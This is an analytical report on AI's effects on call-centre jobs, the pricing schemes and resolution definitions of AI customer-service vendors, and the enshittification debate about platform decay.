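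Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but it presented suggestive evidence that young people were about 14% less likely to find a job in one of them than in 2022. The 14% figure comes from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, so it does not share the weaknesses of ADP's sample of firms. It supports the finding that firms are hiring fewer young people while keeping the staff they have. Anthropic earns money from the automation it measures, but a fall in entry-level hiring is bad publicity for AI, so the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

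Neither American study covers offshore workers, but similar patterns have appeared in other rich countries. Goldman Sachs found that job growth has slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to automation by AI, and call centres were among the clearest cases. The slowdown was strongest in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to a Korean news report by 이 (2026), *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* ("New recruits and call centres are at risk"). Interest rates also rose in all of these countries, so the similar slowdowns are not by themselves evidence that AI was the cause.

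### Old automation and new

The effect of language models on employment is hardest to separate from that of older software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes falling demand for representatives to self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, which let customers do simple tasks themselves. Centrica's chief executive blamed a similar shift for the company's job cuts.

The timing is weak evidence that language models contributed to the decline. Apps and phone menus spread gradually for more than a decade while the worldwide call-centre workforce kept growing, and the first year-on-year decline in Revelio's data came in 2024. But a slow trend could have reached a turning point that year by coincidence, particularly if firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

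Stronger evidence would come from tracking contacts, human agents and outsourced hours at companies that adopted AI agents and at similar companies that adopted them later. If AI was replacing staff, their numbers should fall soon after adoption, first in the channels and types of request that the software took over, while the number of customers helped stayed the same or rose. Such comparisons have problems too, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, because early adopters may already have been planning cuts and other firms may stop hiring before they adopt anything.

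Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this comparison because ADP's records do not identify the firms. Instead, they grouped American states by how much each state's workers used Claude. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest use. This is only modest support, because states that adopt AI quickly also differ in other ways.

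AI is probably reducing the hiring of human agents, especially young ones, in rich countries. The size of the effect is uncertain because offshoring and older forms of automation also reduce hiring there.

### A way into office work

American employers will usually hire customer service representatives with a high-school diploma and no experience, and train them in two to four weeks. Their median wage was $21.53 an hour in May 2025, compared with $24.51 for all occupations. Experienced representatives can become supervisors.

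Call-centre work has mattered more in middle- and lower-income countries, where Revelio describes it as one of the most reliable routes into formal office work. Revelio also cites a working paper by the UN's International Labour Organization on the jobs in these countries that automation threatens most. These are a small share of all jobs, but many are entry-level office posts that have given women and young people a path to steady employment.

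Revelio tracked former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Only 10.8% moved into the better-paid fields it follows: technical support, software and data, and "customer success", which means helping business clients get the most from a product. Median pay in these moves rose by 7% to 13%. Half of all those who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

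The 10.8% may even be too high, since people who move into software jobs are more likely to keep a professional profile than people who become taxi drivers. It also covers only those who left, and many human agents stay and become supervisors or trainers. The number of better-paid office jobs is still growing in these countries, so former agents could in principle move into them, but most don't.

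The loss therefore falls mainly on people who would have taken a call-centre job as their first step out of informal work. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article by J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times, identifies entry-level opportunities as the main challenge for the Philippines, even while total employment grows.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of customer service employment range from slow growth to collapse. In the most cautious official forecast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of American representatives will fall by 141,800, or 5.3%, to 2,524,100 in 2035. The Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects larger losses only for cashiers and general office clerks, while total employment is projected to grow by 3.5%. But the projected ten-year loss is barely larger than the loss of 130,180 jobs that the Bureau's own survey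 recorded in one year. The projection assumes that technology will gradually take over more tasks, and it looks too optimistic unless the recent fall was mostly a correction after the pandemic.

The analyst firm Cavell forecasts that the number of human agents worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Cavell also estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created. Its forecast of more than 2% growth a year conflicts with Revelio's count, in which the world total was already falling in 2025.

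In 2022 IBPAP, the Philippine industry's trade association, set a target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it cut the target to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, and the lower figure would mean fewer workers than in 2025. Its president blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries. Because a trade association has reason to sound optimistic about its industry, a cut this large is stronger evidence than its growth figures.

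*How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, predicts that American customer service job adverts, which were already falling, will fall further. Press coverage also attributes to Forrester a forecast that half of call-centre staff could lose their jobs by 2030. Halving the workforce between 2025 and 2030 would require a fall of about 13% a year. Employment in the American occupation fell by 4.8% in its worst recent year, and Revelio's world total has fallen by about 2% a year since its peak.

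The pace could increase as AI agents improve, and high turnover means that firms could reduce staff without mass layoffs. But the best AI agents still fail about half of the banking tasks in *τ³-Bench*, and firms will need people for such requests until the software can handle them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone", but in May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would replace workers.

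## What AI support costs, and who gets the savings

How much work a firm hands to an AI agent depends on the agent's price as well as its ability. Vendors mainly charge per human user, per conversation, per action or per resolution. For the same 100,000 contacts, bills based on their published prices can differ by a factor of five.

### Four ways to charge

Most office software costs a fixed sum per user, and vendors still sell AI assistants this way. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $125 per user per month for unlimited use by employees, so a firm with 100 human agents pays $150,000 a year however many contacts they handle.

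Charging per conversation suits an AI agent better than charging per user, because no one at the firm uses it. When Salesforce launched its Agentforce AI agents, it charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem. Decagon offers a price per conversation or a higher price per resolution. Most of its clients chose to pay per conversation, according to its director of product, Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*.

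In May 2025 Salesforce (2025) added a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record. In its example, a customer who asks where an order is sets off two actions, one to identify the customer and one to fetch the order, which together cost $0.20, a tenth of the price per conversation. Actions on the phone cost $0.15 each, so changing a reservation in four actions costs $0.60.

Under the fourth method, outcome-based pricing, clients pay only when the AI agent achieves an agreed result, usually a resolution. Intercom launched its AI agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. The price was still $0.99 in September 2026. Salesforce introduced a ready-made "Help Agent" at $2 per resolution in July 2026. In March 2025 Zendesk, which also sells customer service software, listed $1.50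 for resolutions bought in advance and $2 for any others. It has since changed its pricing, and clients now have to ask its sales staff for a quote.

Sierra negotiates each contract and publishes no price. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives examples of results a client might pay for, including a solved problem, an extra sale and a customer persuaded not to cancel. Sierra usually charges nothing when a conversation goes to a human agent, though for simple work such as greeting and routing callers it may charge per conversation.

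### When the customer stops replying

Contracts have to put a price on the silence of a customer who gets an answer and leaves, and the vendors do it differently.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its Fin AI agent resolves, whether the resolution is confirmed or assumed. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* calls a resolution confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore charges for an assumed resolution even if the customer left frustrated. According to Stripe, Intercom originally charged only when a customer confirmed that the answer had worked.

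Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but its rules do not mention customers who phone instead. It charges nothing if Fin's last message was a clarifying question, or if Fin detects that the customer is frustrated and escalates. Its rule for customers who ask for a person is harder to defend, because Fin can first ask for some details, and if the customer then stops replying, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it.

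When Salesforce announced the Help Agent, it promised not to charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but the formal exemption is narrower. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Salesforce bills for a resolution if the conversation had at least two turns, the customer's last feedback was not explicitly negative, and the customer did not escalate. An explicitly positive last comment makes the conversation billable even after an escalation. Salesforce counts silence as a resolution after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call. When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Salesforce executive Prasad Raje said the company has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

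Zendesk has the strictest rule on paper. If the customer has not followed up after 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the request was satisfactorily resolved. Since May 2026 Zendesk has charged only for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions". It calls the rest "contained resolutions". But the model has only the text, so it cannot check whether a promised refund arrived, and Zendesk itself runs the check that determines how much it can charge.

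| Vendor's scheme | Customer gets an answer and never replies | Customer asks for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | $0.99, cancelled if the customer returns to the same conversation | Usually free; $0.99 if the firm programmed the handover as part of a procedure |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2, after at least two turns | Free, unless the customer's last feedback was positive |
| Zendesk | Charged only if a language model judges the request solved | Free |
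| Decagon, per conversation | Same charge as any other conversation | Same charge as any other conversation |

The success rates that vendors advertise also depend on how they define success. Salesforce gives Fin's average resolution rate as 76%, and says Agentforce resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on Salesforce's own help site. If a customer who stops replying counts as a success, these rates fall between the containment rate and the true resolution rate.

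Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the "automated resolution rate" now includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones. The new formula would have raised the rate from 30% to 50% for a client with 300 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations, with no change in its customers' experience.

Bill Staikos, a customer service consultant quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, thinks the hard question is who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or leaves unhappy. A stricter contract could cancel the charge if the customer made contact again through any channel about the same problem within seven days. Vendors could fairly object that not every repeat contact is a failure, so the two sides could agree in advance on a normal rate of repeat contacts and adjust the bill only for those above it.

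### What each method rewards

Sierra argues that a vendor paid per human user has a conflict of interest, because a good AI agent reduces the number of users. Sierra benefits from this argument, but it is sound. Zendesk still bases the number of resolutions included in a plan on how many human agents the client has. Before May 2026, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the allowance was 5 to 15 a month per human agent, up to 10,000 a year. A client that halved its staff could therefore lose half its included resolutions just as it began to need more.

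When a client pays per conversation, the vendor earns the same whether or not it solves the customer's problem, and it may earn a second fee if the customer comes back about the same problem. Jiang defends this pricing, arguing that it gives the vendor no reason to avoid difficult cases or pass off a partial answer as a resolution, and that nobody has to disagree about what counts as one. The vendor's incentive to do good work is then the risk of losing the client, and that incentive is weaker if leaving is expensive.

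Charging per action makes the client pay for inefficiency and failed attempts, but it is still cheap for simple requests. If the AI agent resolves half its conversations, the client pays for two conversations per resolution, so $0.10 per action is cheaper than Fin's $0.99 per resolution as long as conversations average fewer than five actions.

Paying per resolution moves the risk of failure to the vendor, which earns nothing for a conversation that a human agent has to finish. But it also gives the vendor a reason to delay escalation, and late handovers to human agents went badly on Taobao. By default, Intercom's Fin escalates frustrated customers, even though Intercom then forgoes the fee. A flat price per resolution also favours easy work, because the vendor earns as much for a password reset as for a disputed payment. A fee for each "saved" cancellation instead rewards the vendor for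 keeping customers who wanted to leave.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm gets 100,000 contacts a year and spends $6 on each when human agents handle them, or $600,000 in total. It then has an AI agent answer everyone first. Half the conversations end without a human agent, and the vendor charges $0.99 for each of those. The firm now pays $49,500 for the software and $300,000 for the other 50,000 contacts, a total of $349,500.

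Suppose the vendor counted 10,000 customers' problems as resolved when they were not, and those customers come back to a human agent. That adds $60,000, for a total of $409,500. The firm has paid the vendor $49,500 for 40,000 real resolutions, or $1.24 each. If all 10,000 customers returned to the same conversation, a rule like Intercom's would take $9,900 off the vendor's bill.

The calculation still overstates the savings, because it uses the same cost for every contact. If the AI agent instead gets the easy half, and these contacts would have cost only $3.60 each with human agents, the same ratio as in the staffing example, then the other half must cost $8.40 each. The firm spends $420,000 on the harder half, $36,000 on the 10,000 easy contacts that come back, and $49,500 on the software. The total is $505,500, so the firm saves 16% instead of the 42% in the first calculation.

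The table applies both assumptions to other prices. In every row with an AI agent, 10,000 customers come back and reach a person.

| Price of the AI agent | Vendor's bill | Total if every contact costs $6 | Total if the AI agent gets the easy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $0.10 per action, four actions per conversation | $40,000 | $400,000 | $496,000 |
| $0.99 per resolution | $49,500 | $409,500 | $505,500 |
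| $2 per resolution | $100,000 | $460,000 | $556,000 |
| $3 per resolution | $150,000 | $510,000 | $606,000 |
| $2 per conversation | $200,000 | $560,000 | $656,000 |

At $2 per conversation, the firm loses money if the AI agent handles only the easy half of conversations. This may help explain why the price drew criticism, as Martin reports, and why Salesforce added alternatives to it.

The cost of human agents matters just as much. If the firm uses an outsourcer that charges $3 per contact, handling everything with people costs $300,000. Sending the easy half to an AI agent at $0.99 per resolution brings the total to $277,500, a saving of only 7.5%. At $2 per resolution, the firm would pay more than it would using only people. Low offshore wages therefore protect some jobs in Manila that would already be worth automating in Ohio.

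An AI assistant is cheaper to try. If each contact takes ten minutes, the firm needs about 14 human agents for its 100,000 contacts, so an assistant at Salesforce's price of $125 per agent a month would cost $21,000 a year. If the assistant cut working hours by 12%, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated for the software company they studied, the firm would save up to $72,000. If it shortened chats by only 1.1%, as Alibaba's did, the firm would save less than $7,000, which wouldn't cover the price of the assistant.

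### Cheaper models and dearer resolutions

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a language model has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an extreme example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

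In January 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost per resolution for customer service AI would exceed $3 by 2030, more than many offshore human agents cost. It gave three reasons: data centres are getting more expensive, AI vendors will stop selling below cost, and firms will use AI for more complex requests, which need more computing and more skilled staff.

Both can be true, because they measure different things. Roodman holds performance fixed and asks what it costs. Gartner is forecasting what firms will pay for whatever performance they use in 2030, including the people who run it. A rough formula shows what goes into that:

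cost per resolution = cost per conversation ÷ share resolved + yearly fixed costs ÷ number of resolutions

The cost per conversation rises when the AI agent uses a newer model or does more work. Patrick Quinlan, the Gartner analyst behind the forecast, says in *AI's Broken Promise* (Fisher, 2026) that the newest models use three to ten times as many tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, for similar interactions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls very fast, but that much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. A bank that wants software to handle disputed payments will buy the most accurate model. The best models succeed in roughly 50% of cases in Sierra's banking test, and at that rate each resolution costs about twice as much as each conversation.

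Subsidies are the weakest part of the argument. Fisher's article mentions unattributed estimates that language model vendors subsidise their prices by up to 90%. If this is right, and a resolution uses $0.30 of model time at today's price, ending the subsidy would raise that to $3. But one more year of Roodman's trend would bring it down to $0.23. Even if conversations also needed ten times as many tokens, the trend would offset both increases in under two years. Ending subsidies could push the cost above $3 in 2030 only if the trend slowed sharply or firms kept moving to more expensive models.

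Fixed costs are a better reason to take Gartner seriously. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists some of what a firm needs besides the model, including software to coordinate the system, controls on what it may do, and search over the firm's documents. All of this needs maintenance. If a firm employs one specialist to do it at a total cost of $150,000 a year, that adds $3 to the cost of each resolution at 50,000 resolutions a year, but only three cents at five million.

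A forecast above $3 is therefore believable for a small firm with complicated requests, but much less so for a large retailer whose customers mostly ask where their parcels are. Gartner published no calculation with the forecast, and it sells advice to the managers it is warning. Quinlan suggests using a language model to find out what the customer wants and then passing the request to a human agent or cheaper rule-based software, which would keep costs down whether prices rise or fall.

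Regulation could also raise costs. Gartner expects that rules guaranteeing access to a person will increase the number of contacts human agents handle by 30% by 2028. In the example where the AI agent gets the easy half at $0.99, that increase would send 18,000 more customers to human agents and cut the firm's saving from $94,500 to $47,520.

### The vendor, the outsourcer and the firm

In that example, the AI agent removes $144,000 of human work. The vendor gets $49,500, about a third, and the firm keeps the rest. At $2 per resolution, the vendor would get $100,000 and the firm $44,000. The vendor can charge at most what the human work would have cost, and competition from other vendors determines how much less it has to charge.

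Published prices give mixed evidence about that competition. Fin cost $0.99 per resolution in 2023 and the same three years later, although the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen many times over. Some of the saving probably went into better models, which let clients automate more contacts at the same unit price, and some may have gone into Intercom's profit margin. Salesforce has in effect cut its price by charging $2 per resolution instead of $2 per conversation. If the AI agent resolves half its conversations, that halves the cost of each resolution. Large clients also negotiate undisclosed discounts.

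Competition weakened in one respect on 10 September 2026, when Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce now sells resolutions at both $0.99 and $2. Fin had more than 30,000 clients, so Salesforce paid about $120,000 for each, the list price of about 121,000 resolutions at $0.99. The purchase included other software and a research team, but Salesforce evidently does not expect competition to eliminate profits in this business soon.

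Large firms can also keep the savings by building their own AI agent on a freely available model. T-Tech and Nubank both run service agents on versions of Alibaba's Qwen. They pay for computing and engineers instead of a fee per resolution, which makes sense only for a firm with enough customer contacts to spread the engineers' salaries over.

An outsourcer that bills by the hour gets none of the saving, because it can no longer charge for contacts the software resolves. In the example, human work falls by 24%. The outsourcer can instead run the AI agent itself and charge its client per resolved contact, keeping whatever part of the saving competition doesn't force it to pass on. That part has probably been small so far, since revenue per worker in the Philippine industry rose by only about 2% in 2025.

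### Lower prices or longer hours

Whether customers get any of the savings depends on competition in the firm's own market. When several firms compete closely and can all buy the same AI agent, their costs all fall, and competition lowers prices by nearly the full saving. If only one firm's costs fall, it can keep the savings, because its rivals' higher costs still set the price.

In the simplest textbook model, even a monopolist passes on part of a cost saving to its customers. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at price *a*, and each extra customer costs the firm *c*, then the most profitable price is (*a* + *c*) / 2. When *c* falls by a dollar, the price falls by fifty cents. This result applies to costs that vary with the number of customers, as most customer service costs do. A cut in a fixed cost, such as the salary of the head of support, gives the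 monopolist no reason to change its price.

So far, no good evidence shows that shoppers pay less because of AI support, and such evidence would be hard to find. If the firm in the example sells a million orders a year, its saving of $94,500 is about nine cents an order. On a $50 order, that is 0.2%, too little to distinguish from the effects of changes in wages, delivery charges and discounts. Klarna's claimed saving of $60 million is only around 1.5% of a year's revenue, judging by its revenue per employee and headcount. A researcher would have to compare the prices of many similar firms before and after they adopted AI agents, and few firms publish the date they did so.

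Customers are more likely to benefit through longer hours. Keeping one human agent available at every hour of the year takes about seven people (8,760 hours divided by 1,250 productive hours each), which a small shop cannot afford for a few questions a night. With AI support at $0.99 per resolution, the shop pays only for the questions that get resolved. A customer who gets an answer at midnight may also place an order, which gives the shop its own reason to offer longer hours. Many firms in Gartner's 2025 survey were already serving more customers with the same staff. Gartner also predicts that 10% of the Fortune 500 will double their spending on customer service by 2030 to offer more personal service.

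### Paying to reach a person

Some firms already charge for human help. Many airlines add a fee when a customer books by phone, and business software companies commonly sell support plans that give customers on more expensive tiers faster access to an engineer. Since 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has included help from a real person in a paid subscription, Meta Verified. Phone-booking fees and paid support plans are older than AI agents, so they do not show that AI has made human service a luxury.

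AI agents do widen the cost gap that makes such fees attractive. In the example, the software costs $0.99 per resolution and a difficult contact with a human agent costs $8.40. A firm that charged the difference could cut prices for everyone else, and customers who never need help would stop paying for those who do.

The customers who most need a human agent are often those the firm or its software has failed. If a firm charges $8.40 to reach a person, a customer it has overcharged by $5 loses money by complaining, even if the complaint succeeds. Refunding the fee whenever the firm was at fault would solve most of this problem, as long as someone other than the AI agent decided who was at fault.

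## The enshittification thesis: is platform decay inevitable?

A firm can charge customers to reach a person, or keep all the savings from its AI agent, only as long as customers put up with it. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer and digital-rights activist, has a theory about what companies do to people who cannot easily leave. He calls the result enshittification, which the American Dialect Society chose as its word of the year for 2023. Many people now use the word for anything that gets worse. Doctorow doesn't mind, but he also gives it a narrower meaning that applies to platforms, which are companies such as Facebook, Amazon and Uber that connect two groups and make money from their dealings with each other.

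Cory Doctorow set out the thesis in January 2023, in *Tiktok's enshittification*. A platform is first good to its users, then treats them worse to benefit its business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Finally, it takes value back from the business customers too, keeps it for its owner, and then dies.

Value here means what economists call surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to someone and what they give up for it in money, time or privacy. A platform can give users surplus by charging little or showing them what they want to see, and take it back by doing the reverse.

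### The three stages at Facebook and Amazon

Doctorow's fullest example is Facebook, which he describes in *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (2024). When it opened to the public in 2006, Facebook offered users a feed of posts from people they had chosen to follow, and said it would not spy on them. Investors paid for this service. Once users' friends had joined, Facebook used users' data to sell cheap, precisely targeted ads, and gave publishers free traffic by showing their articles to people who had not asked for them.

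In the third stage, Facebook showed people even less from the accounts they followed and filled the space with ads and paid posts. It charged advertisers more and did less to protect them from fraud. Publishers who wanted readers had to put whole articles on Facebook and leave out links to their own websites.

According to Doctorow, Amazon went the same way. It sold goods below cost to attract shoppers, then charged outside sellers low commissions to attract them too, and now takes more than 45% of the price of what they sell. Amazon disputes this. A spokesperson told Planet Money (*A theory why the internet is going down the toilet*, 2025) that its selling fees are 15% or less in most categories, and that the rest pays for optional services such as delivery and advertising. Both figures could be accurate, as the disagreement is over whether shoppers would still find sellers who did without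 the optional services.

### Why people stay

A service has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and Facebook is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it. Switching costs are everything a person gives up by leaving a service. An Amazon customer who leaves loses the delivery subscription they have already paid for and e-books that work only with Amazon's software.

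Network effects produce a switching cost that nobody can reduce alone. Someone with 200 friends on Facebook might move if all of them did, but they would have to agree on when and where to go. Posner (2024), in *Labor market traps*, uses the term "product market trap" for cases in which all users would be better off if everyone switched, but they cannot coordinate. In such a trap, continued use of a service does not show that people prefer it.

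*Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*, a comparison of Facebook, Wikipedia, Digg and Reddit, finds that users have the most influence while a platform is small. As it grows, their threats to leave become less believable, but boycotts by businesses and regulation by governments have more effect. This supports Doctorow's account of how users lose out, but fits less well with his third stage, in which business customers lose their power too.

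### Changing the terms for one person at a time

Software can set a different price, search ranking or rate of pay for each person on each visit. Doctorow calls this "twiddling", after the knobs on a machine. A supermarket, by contrast, has to change the label to raise a price, and every shopper sees the same label.

Doctorow's examples mostly come from gig work. In a 2025 talk, reported in *Cory Doctorow on how we lost the internet* (Edge, 2025), he described apps that offer shifts to American nurses. He said the companies first buy data on nurses' credit-card debts, then offer less to nurses who owe more because they are more likely to accept. He also said Uber raises its offers to drivers who turn down rides, then lowers them in steps too small to notice once the drivers start accepting.

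Twiddling makes gradual decay possible because the owner can test how much worse each person's terms can get before they object. It also makes the decay hard to prove, since nobody sees anyone else's terms. In an essay that Communications of the ACM republished, Doctorow writes that for every change that attracts a state attorney general's attention, dozens of smaller ones go unnoticed.

The flexibility of software can also help users. In *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024), Doctorow points out that users could, in theory, run programs that reverse changes that platforms make. Ad blockers are a familiar example.

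### Four constraints

Doctorow argues that all companies would like to charge more and deliver less, and that four things used to stop them. He does not think the people who ran technology companies in the 2000s were nicer than those who run them now.

| Constraint | How it protects users | Why Doctorow thinks it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Users can go to a rival | From the 1980s, governments let large firms buy their rivals; Facebook bought Instagram |
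| Regulation | Fines can cost more than cheating earns | A handful of firms can easily agree on what to lobby for, and can afford to do it |
| Interoperability, the ability of different firms' products to work together | Users can install software that undoes a harmful change | Laws such as America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 make it a crime to bypass digital locks |
| Workers' power | Engineers can refuse to make a product worse, or quit | Technology companies have laid off about half a million people since 2023 |

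An example from his lecture shows how ad blockers can constrain a company. A manager calculates that making ads 20% more intrusive would raise revenue per user by 2%. A colleague replies that 20% of users would then install ad blockers and never bring in revenue again. Total revenue would fall by about 18% (0.80 × 1.02 = 0.816), and the plan would pay only if fewer than 2% of users installed ad blockers. If the company can move its users to an app in which ad blockers don't work, the same plan becomes profitable.

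Doctorow's four constraints explain why a company can make its service worse more fully than they explain when it does so. Competition policy became more permissive before Google, Amazon or Facebook existed, yet all three served their users well for years. Doctorow could answer that weak competition does its damage only after a company has locked people in. The dates are a bigger problem for his claim that workers' power held decay back until the mass layoffs, which he dates from 2023. In January 2023 he was already describing Facebook as "terminally enshittified".

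### "Seemingly inevitable" and "not inevitable"

In January 2023 Doctorow called enshittification "a seemingly inevitable consequence" of two features of platforms: they can easily change who gets the value, and they stand between buyers and sellers who depend on each other. By 2025, according to Edge, he was telling an audience of programmers that "the enshitternet was not inevitable". He blamed specific policy choices, which governments could reverse. The state-funded Norwegian Consumer Council also calls enshittification "not a natural law" in *Breaking Free* (2026) and blames a dysfunctional market.

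In March 2026 he used the word "inevitably" again, in *AI "journalists" prove that media bosses don't give a shit*. He wrote that without an outside constraint such as unions, regulation or competition, companies will inevitably use automation to increase quantity at the expense of quality. Call centres were one of his examples.

These statements are compatible if the thesis is conditional, meaning that decay follows unless something outside the company prevents it, and societies can choose whether to prevent it. But the 2026 version is much broader than the original. It leaves out locked-in users and business customers, so it applies to any firm that automates anything.

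A conditional claim like this is also hard to disprove, because whenever a company keeps its service good, a supporter can say that some constraint must have prevented decline. A fair test would have to measure the constraints first, for example by counting a company's serious rivals, and then check whether the services with the weakest constraints got worse.

Doctorow's original argument has three premises:

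1. Users are locked in, so most of them will stay if the service gets worse.
2. The owner earns more by making it worse.
3. No competitor, regulator, software tool or group of workers prevents it.

If all three are true of a company that tries to maximise its profit, the service will get worse. Critics have challenged each of them.

### Are users locked in, or do they like it?

In a 2026 article for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that has invested in social media companies, Ruby Thelot, who teaches at New York University, argued that enshittification isn't real. His main argument, which Wendy Grossman quotes in net.wars' *Network lock-in*, is that more people use Instagram every year, they spend longer on it each day, and their reported satisfaction has grown. Thelot thinks the people who complain have outgrown services that now suit someone else, and that the theory gives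 them an excuse to keep using what they say they hate.

Grossman accepts that people dislike change and that those who came online earliest complain the loudest, but she argues that school groups and clubs are hard to move. She cites University of New South Wales research finding that platforms don't need to addict people if they can make it harder to leave. 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real* adds that people need LinkedIn to find work and that some local authorities post important news on social media first. On ECGI's podcast *How to Stop Ensh\*ttification Before It Kills the Internet*, Doctorow similarly said that people tolerate worse service because the law has allowed companies to make switching harder and eliminate competitors, not because they value the platform so highly.

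Cases in which leaving a platform became easier are better evidence of lock-in than usage figures, because contented and trapped users both log in every day. When Facebook was new, it offered people a program that logged in to their Myspace accounts and copied their messages across, so they could join without losing touch with friends who had stayed. Many people switched, which suggests that some of the loyalty to Myspace had been lock-in.

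Bluesky, a rival to X (formerly Twitter), has no such program. By October 2025 it had more than 40 million registered accounts, but its number of daily users had fallen about 40% in a year, according to figures in a study by the American Customer Satisfaction Index, a survey company (ACSI, 2026). People who had joined easily may have stopped using it because their contacts were elsewhere. They may also have been disappointed, since Bluesky's satisfaction score fell from 82 out of 100 to 73.

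### Krugman's model: a jump in price, then stagnation

In *The General Theory of Enshittification*, the economist Paul Krugman argues that the same logic applies to any business with strong network effects, not just social platforms. In his small mathematical model, a company choosing its price over time charges little while its customer base grows, then raises the price in a single jump, after which the customer base stops growing.

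Suppose a service is worth $5 a month to each user, plus $1 for every million people who use it, and costs the owner $4 a month per user to run. With one million users, it is worth $6 a month to each of them. If the owner charges $6, it makes a profit of $2 million a month, but nobody new has a reason to join because the price equals what the service is worth to them.

Suppose the owner charges $1 instead, and over two years the service grows steadily to 10 million users, which is everyone who might want it. The owner loses $3 a month per user on an average of 5.5 million users, or $396 million over the two years. But the service is now worth $15 a month to each user. By charging just under that, the owner makes a profit of nearly $110 million a month and recovers the loss in about four months.

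The price rises all at once because a low price serves only to attract more users. While the service is growing, each month at a low price increases what the owner can charge later. Once there is nobody left to attract, the owner gives up about $140 million for every further month at $1 and gains no users in return.

The owner also has a reason to stop at $15. Above that price people leave, and each departure makes the service worth less to those who remain. So in Krugman's model the company stops growing but stays profitable, and he suspects that Doctorow's last stage, in which platforms die, is wishful thinking. He points to Facebook, whose user numbers had levelled off without collapsing. Its parent, Meta, has since reported its first decline in users, of 20 million, according to 404 Media. That is less than 1% of the more than three billion people who use its apps every day.

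Doctorow thinks this balance is fragile, and the example shows how it could fail. Suppose the owner charges $15.50 and a million people leave. The service is now worth $14 to those who remain, so cutting the price to $14.50 would not stop others from leaving. The company's survival therefore depends on not going too far. The owner in Krugman's model knows exactly where the limit is, but Doctorow expects real companies to exceed it because individual managers and shareholders want quick returns and each pushes for a little more.

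Krugman's model leaves out quality, so a company can squeeze its customers only through the price. He says a real company could equally make the product worse or force people to watch ads, and might do so gradually to avoid notice. A service that is free to its users has few other ways to squeeze them.

### Belleflamme: nobody can take all the value

The economist Paul Belleflamme assessed the thesis in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?* (2025) and summarised his assessment in *"Enshittification", Explained*. He agrees with the beginning of Doctorow's story. A new ride-hailing app needs drivers to attract passengers and passengers to attract drivers, so it typically offers one group very generous terms and makes its money from the other. It may later reverse these roles. Some apps cut bonuses once they had enough drivers, and turned to attracting passengers.

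But he rejects the claim that a platform can take back all the value, because its users help to create that value. In the example above, if one million of the 10 million users leave, the owner loses more than the $11 a month it earned from each of them. The service is then worth only $14 to the other nine million, so the owner has to charge them less, and monthly profit falls by 18%, from about $110 million to $90 million.

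The loss can be larger if the people who leave are the ones who made the service good. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) criticises earlier economic models for treating quality as something the owner sets directly. On a social network, quality depends largely on what users post, so an owner who drives away the best contributors cannot restore quality just by showing fewer ads.

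According to *Market Power in Digital Markets*, every platform faces a trade-off between earning more from each interaction and having more interactions. Large platforms may not have reached the point at which making their services worse stops being profitable. In *The end of optimization*, Karpf (2025) argues that degrading the user experience "isn't costing them". He says Google's search results have got worse, Facebook has filled up with low-quality AI content and Amazon with fake reviews, yet all three still dominate their markets.

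Belleflamme's objection is stronger against Doctorow's slogan than against his theory. In the McLuhan lecture, Doctorow says that a platform in the third stage tries to leave just enough value to stop people from quitting, which is the same limit that Krugman's owner finds. Belleflamme accepts that dominant platforms often get worse but survive and stay profitable.

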